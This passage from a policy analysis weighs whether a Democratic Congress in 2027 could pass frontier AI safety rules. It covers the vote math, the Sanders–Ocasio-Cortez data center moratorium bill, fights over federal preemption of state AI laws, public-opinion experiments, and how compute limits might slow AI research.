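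The second obstacle is that Democrats realistically need Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With 56 senators and 261 House members, the upper limit Hashim gave the morning after the election, they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives. Trump has signed a safety accord and allowed something close to licensing, so signing a bill would not require him to reverse himself. But it would replace a system that his officials run at their own discretion with one that courts and Congress could supervise.

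Democrats also have to agree with one another, and Irwin and colleagues describe several camps. Progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders want moratoria and protections for workers, while another group supports the safety organizations' proposals, such as independent audits. Others would start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have, or with limits on features that addict children. One party insider described the camps as "various tribes warring in the dark". Irwin and colleagues add that the party needs policies that voters will feel in their daily lives. That favors the economic bills, since few voters would notice an audit of a frontier model.

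A forecast of passage has to multiply these chances:

$$P = P(\text{one Democratic bill}) \times P(\text{60 votes}) \times P(\text{signature}),$$

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If all three are 60 percent, the result is about 22 percent. For the law to be an even bet, each would have to be about 79 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much optimism the forecast needs, and Hashim's deadline of a few months makes it harder to meet. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had almost no opponents in Congress and still took eleven months from introduction to signature. A strong frontier law at some point in 2027 is plausible, but one by the spring is unlikely unless something frightens Congress again.

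Another serious incident would raise all three chances. The Super Intelligence Force could also change them when its 120 days end in February. If it recommends binding rules, Trump could sign a bill as his own policy. If it reports that the companies are keeping their promises, Republicans will have a reason to wait.

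## Whether economic backlash carries safety rules or displaces them

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have a Democratic majority that voters worried about the cost of living helped elect. People who want safety rules for AI disagree about whether to welcome that worry. An economic law might have safety rules attached, be converted into a safety law, lead to safety rules later, or crowd them out. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from bills that did not become law, but it bears on all four outcomes.

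### A halt with conditions

On March 25, 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that combines economic grievances with safety concerns. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts if they have very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws on safety, workers and the side effects of data centers, and expressly ended the moratorium.

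The economic conditions would bar data centers built after the halt from raising anyone's electricity bill, worsening climate change or taking government subsidies, and would let local communities refuse them. Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, which no government knows how to do, and make the companies share their wealth with the public.

The safety condition is shorter. It would require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Drug makers have had to prove their products safe and effective since 1962, but an existing agency enforced that rule and the statute described the evidence it required. The moratorium bill names no agency, test or capability threshold, so its condition, read literally, covers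 a spelling checker as well as a frontier model. If Congress licensed only the most powerful models, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would, opponents of data centers could argue that the condition had not been met.

The condition also applies only when a company releases a model. A company could train a dangerous model and use it in its own research without asking anyone. Some of the incidents that alarmed lawmakers in the summer of 2026 involved unreleased models, which a rule about release would not have covered.

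One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could end the halt with a one-sentence law without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions would mainly serve to put pressure on AI companies. These companies now do well when Congress does nothing, but under a halt they would lose money every month and have a reason to lobby for a law. They would presumably lobby for the cheapest law that ended the halt.

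The bill contains no safety rules of its own, so it is not quite a case of attached safety rules. Its sponsors hope such rules would follow it, but it had little chance of working that way. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WRTV, describes it as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and the only Senate action listed in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is its referral to the Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

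The permitting law that Congress passed in the last weeks of the year was a better test of whether safety rules would be attached to economic legislation. The law makes large computing sites pay for transmission. The Senate voted for it on November 19, the day Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of the rewritten FRONTIER Act. President Trump signed the permitting law on December 3, the day Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The law was finished before the newest safety bills were ready, and it did not include the frontier rules.

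Timing was probably not the only obstacle. The fuel economy standards of 1975 made up for the price ceilings in the same act. Dividing the cost of power lines has no similar link to testing AI models. Legislators could create one, for example by offering faster grid connections to developers that pass a safety audit, but none of the three main frontier bills is built around such a link.

### Conversion and later rules

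No AI bill has yet turned from an economic bill into a safety law, as Senator Kefauver's drug bill did in 1962. The nearest case is the Great American AI Act, which began in June 2026 as a collection of measures. According to DLA Piper, it included text from several bipartisan bills, one of which would write the Commerce Department's AI testing center into statute and give it a director. By July only the frontier rules remained, in the FRONTIER Act. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, called that act "the latest version" of the same framework. But frontier safety had been central to the draft from the start, so this was a mixed bill that became narrower.

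Conditions for turning an economic bill into a safety law were better in September 2026. Members of both parties were calling for safety rules while the Ratepayer Protection Act was on its way to the House floor, but the House passed it without any provisions on dangerous models. Thalidomide changed Kefauver's bill partly because that bill already dealt with how companies tested drugs, and a bill about electricity rates gives legislators much less to build on.

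An economic law can lead to safety rules only if it leaves behind an agency or a coalition that wants them. The railroad commission of 1887 could demand reports, and it used them to count brakemen's deaths. The new permitting law gives more work to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has no staff to evaluate AI models. FERC will learn where the largest computing sites are and how much power they draw, which might someday help officials enforce a limit on training compute. The Sanders bill would go further by having the Secretary of Energy publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, backed by subpoenas and inspections. But the reports would cover water, noise, wages, emissions and financing, not training runs or safety incidents, so they would supply evidence for the next utility or labor law.

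A coalition seems more likely than an agency to carry safety rules forward. Public Citizen, Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action, groups better known for consumer and economic campaigns, signed the September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards. The coalition formed without any economic law, so it is not strictly a case of safety rules following one, but it shows that economic campaigners will ask for frontier rules if someone drafts the request.

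### What Congress offered for overriding the states

Legislators can also bargain away safety rules on frontier models in exchange for measures on household bills or jobs. The long fight over preemption is the natural place to look for such a trade, because those who want Congress to override state AI laws have had to offer something in return.

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in President Trump's 2025 tax bill. Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported fears that the threat of losing federal funds would limit what Texas legislators could do about AI. The final version of the proposed ban was cut to five years, but it would still have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to a Public Citizen count in Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*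 (2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In this case, an economic bill nearly carried the repeal of state AI rules instead of new safety rules.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. They considered pairing the override with rules on children's safety online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). In early December, Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of any meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

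Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a litigation team solely to contest state AI rules. States with "onerous" rules would also lose part of their federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, the privacy group, argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

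The 2026 bills offered more. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years in return for federal frontier rules and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. The layoff provision was the clearest economic measure in any of the override bills, but it would have provided data rather than direct help for laid-off workers. The Washington Examiner reported that labor groups still opposed the draft. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought the override made it worse than no law.

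In July the FRONTIER Act dropped the layoff provision and narrowed its override of state law. Broadband Breakfast describes the override as a ban on new state obligations for developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protections for minors and rules for people who use AI. Trahan's November version keeps only what its summary calls "floor preemption", in which federal law replaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones alone.

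A federal floor can be hard to apply. If Congress gave developers seven days to report a critical incident, California's 15-day deadline would fall and New York's 72-hour deadline would survive. But if a third state allowed ten days and counted many more events as incidents, a court would have to decide whether its slower but broader law was "more protective".

From the tax bill to Trahan's rewrite, supporters of an override threatened to withhold federal money, and some offered child protection or federal safety rules. The bills offered almost nothing on electricity or jobs. So far, Congress has not ended state safety laws in exchange for economic relief.

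A deal of that kind could still appear in 2027. Democrats will want results on power bills, and many Republicans will want an override. The companies could easily afford to pay for grid equipment, which adds only about 4 percent to the cost of a large AI data center in the earlier example, in exchange for escaping the frontier laws of California, New York and any state that copies them.

### Worry and floor time

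Some critics of AI companies fear the opposite displacement, in which talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this "distraction argument" into premises. One premise is that political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI, and another is that talk of extinction distracts from real harms through effects like this.

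In the three experiments on 10,800 people mentioned earlier, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts the public. They preregistered the experiments and ran them between February and June 2024. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how likely various effects of AI were and how much they would matter.

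Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The third study, which had more participants, found an increase of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

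*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes the result as evidence that fears about AI tend to reinforce one another. That may be right, but the published experiments tested whether fear of extinction weakens concern about present harms. An economic backlash raises the reverse question of whether reading about lost jobs makes people worry less about catastrophe, and the paper does not report this. The experiments also measured opinions minutes after one exposure, while a backlash lasts for months.

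Even conclusive evidence about individuals would not explain what Congress does. A person can worry about both issues at once, but Congress has limited time and staff. The Senate can spend up to 30 hours on debate after each vote to overcome a filibuster, and one contested bill may need several such votes. Committees have a fixed number of hearing days, and few staff members can draft a rule on training compute. Party leaders also want accomplishments to show voters. A voter who is afraid of AI might accept a law on electricity bills as proof that Congress has acted, while remaining just as afraid.

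One of the eleven AI bills that Saxena found waiting for a House vote in September 2026 would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The House passed a bill on power costs that week instead, by 417–3. That bill did not crowd out the safety bill, because a measure with so much support needs little debate. House leaders could have found another hour for rules on advanced AI but were not willing to. An economic bill could take up the time needed for safety rules in the Senate, if Democrats spent the spring of 2027 trying to break a filibuster on jobs or electricity.

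### When an economic law helps

A small model shows what safety advocates should want to know before they support an economic law. Let $s$ be the chance that a safety bill passes on its own over the next few years if Congress passes no economic law on AI. Let $a$ be the chance that an economic law, if one passes, includes the safety rules. If it leaves them out, let $r$ be the chance that they pass later in the same period. With the economic law, the total chance of getting safety rules is

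$$a + (1-a)\,r,$$

so the economic law helps when

$$r > \frac{s-a}{1-a}.$$

If $s = 0.30$ and $a = 0.25$, the threshold is $0.05/0.75$, or about 0.07. The economic law would help safety even if it cut the later chance of a separate safety bill from 30 percent to 8 percent, because the 25 percent chance that safety rules are attached to it would make up for the loss.

These numbers are only illustrative, and 0.25 may be too high for attachment, since the one economic law on AI's costs that Congress has passed left out the frontier rules. If $a$ is 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.22. If $a$ is 0.02, it rises to 0.29, almost the same as $s$. The economic law then helps only if the later chance of a safety bill stays about as high as before, so the question is whether Congress loses interest in AI after passing a law.

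The model treats any safety rule as equal to any other. Attached provisions are often weaker than a law written for the purpose, because their supporters have less control over the text. Let $q$ be the value of the attached rules compared with a separate law. The condition becomes

$$r > \frac{s - aq}{1-a}.$$

If the attached rules are half as good ($q = 0.5$), the threshold rises from 0.07 to 0.23. Bullock objected that the Great American AI Act's override of state laws outweighed its federal protections, which would make $q$ negative. With $q = -0.5$, the threshold is 0.57, far above the 30 percent chance that the safety bill had by itself.

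The model also leaves out timing and incidents. A rule that arrives in 2029 may come too late to prevent the harm it targets. A serious incident would raise all the chances at once and make a ready economic bill more valuable as a vehicle for safety rules. The model also assumes that advocates can influence whether the economic law passes. If an electricity law will pass whatever they do, they should focus on raising $a$ and $q$.

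### The dispute over allies

Much of the disagreement about strategy is about whether joining an economic campaign raises or lowers those numbers. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that it lowers them. A popular movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, whereas useful safety policy keeps changing. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a training threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, would now be defending an outdated rule. Its leaders also could not show members that they were succeeding, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

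Leicht expects a safety movement's unstable goals to let more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and hostility to large companies, take it over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little for safety. Leicht credits the 99–1 vote against the ban to opposition that looked spontaneous and was channelled through the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety funders had organised the calls to senators, the ban's supporters could have dismissed them. Leicht prefers groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people, artists or workers.

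Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the opposite case. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, although the city has a long history of protest. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will deal with AI in some form and that the organised groups that show up will shape the law. McCoy thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and sees these issues as symptoms of a few unaccountable people gaining enormous power, which safety advocates already worry about.

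Some data support McCoy. In a Seismic Foundation survey, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with harms close to their lives, such as lost work and damage to mental health. But concern about jobs might produce demand for a jobs law, and the study doesn't settle whether it would also produce demand for audits of frontier models.

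Leicht's worry about guilt by association also has some support. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. He now tells safety advocates to reach out to people worried about their children or about data centers, because he thinks the present approach has left them stuck.

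The Sanders bill supports each side in part. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting superintelligence, met Sanders in February 2026. The bill he announced the next month cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, alongside predictions about white-collar jobs. So a populist economic bill did include extinction risk, as McCoy would hope. But the safety condition is the vaguest part of the bill and doesn't cover internal use. Leicht had warned that keeping models inside the labs could look like a victory but be counterproductive.

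The ARI letter avoided this mistake because it called for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The difference seems to be who writes the demands. A broad list of signatories did no harm when specialists had drafted the text, which is close to both Leicht's advice and McCoy's.

### What limits would do to research

Safety advocates who support limits on data centers often hope the limits will slow the development of dangerous models. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Sanders's office, lists slowing AI down as a purpose of the bill. It counts more than 100 communities with their own moratoria and 12 states considering one. Local bans probably do little to slow frontier research, because a developer that loses one site can build and train its models in another county.

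A national halt would be different. Companies use computing power to serve customers and to do research, and they can move it from one to the other. A company with 100 units, 60 for customers and 40 for research, might plan to double both every year. A halt would hold its total at 100. In the first year it could raise research to 60 by cutting back its products, so research would grow by 50 percent instead of 100. In the second year it would have planned to use 160 units for research, but it would have only 100 even if it closed every product. The halt would therefore hurt customers first and slow research later.

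Companies would also keep finding better methods. Epoch AI estimated that these bring a threefold gain each year, so a company whose compute did not grow for two years could still do the equivalent of nine times as much, compared with 36 times if its compute had doubled each year. Nine is probably too high, because finding better methods also takes compute. The halt would slow research considerably but not stop it.

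Limits on release could push companies further toward research. If a model has to wait six months for approval, the computers meant to serve its customers are free for other work, and the company's own engineers can use the model in the meantime. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, so an unreleased model is useful to them. Delay would also cost the company revenue, which might eventually reduce its research budget. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The draft SAFE AI Act addresses the problem by having government staff test models before internal use as well as before release.

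Research might also move abroad. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022. During and after the pause, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor became one of the region's fastest-growing locations for them. Johor also had cheaper land and power, so the pause does not fully explain the growth. Data centers are easier to relocate than frontier laboratories, but a laboratory can stay in California and train its models elsewhere.

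The Sanders bill tries to prevent this with export controls. From the day it passed, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and power prices. No country has such a set of laws. Even the European Union's AI Act does not require governments to approve general-purpose models before release, so the ban would cover America's closest allies. The ban would not affect chips already installed abroad, which companies could still rent, or chips that China makes for itself. Chinese developers would lose whatever American hardware they can still buy but could continue to build.
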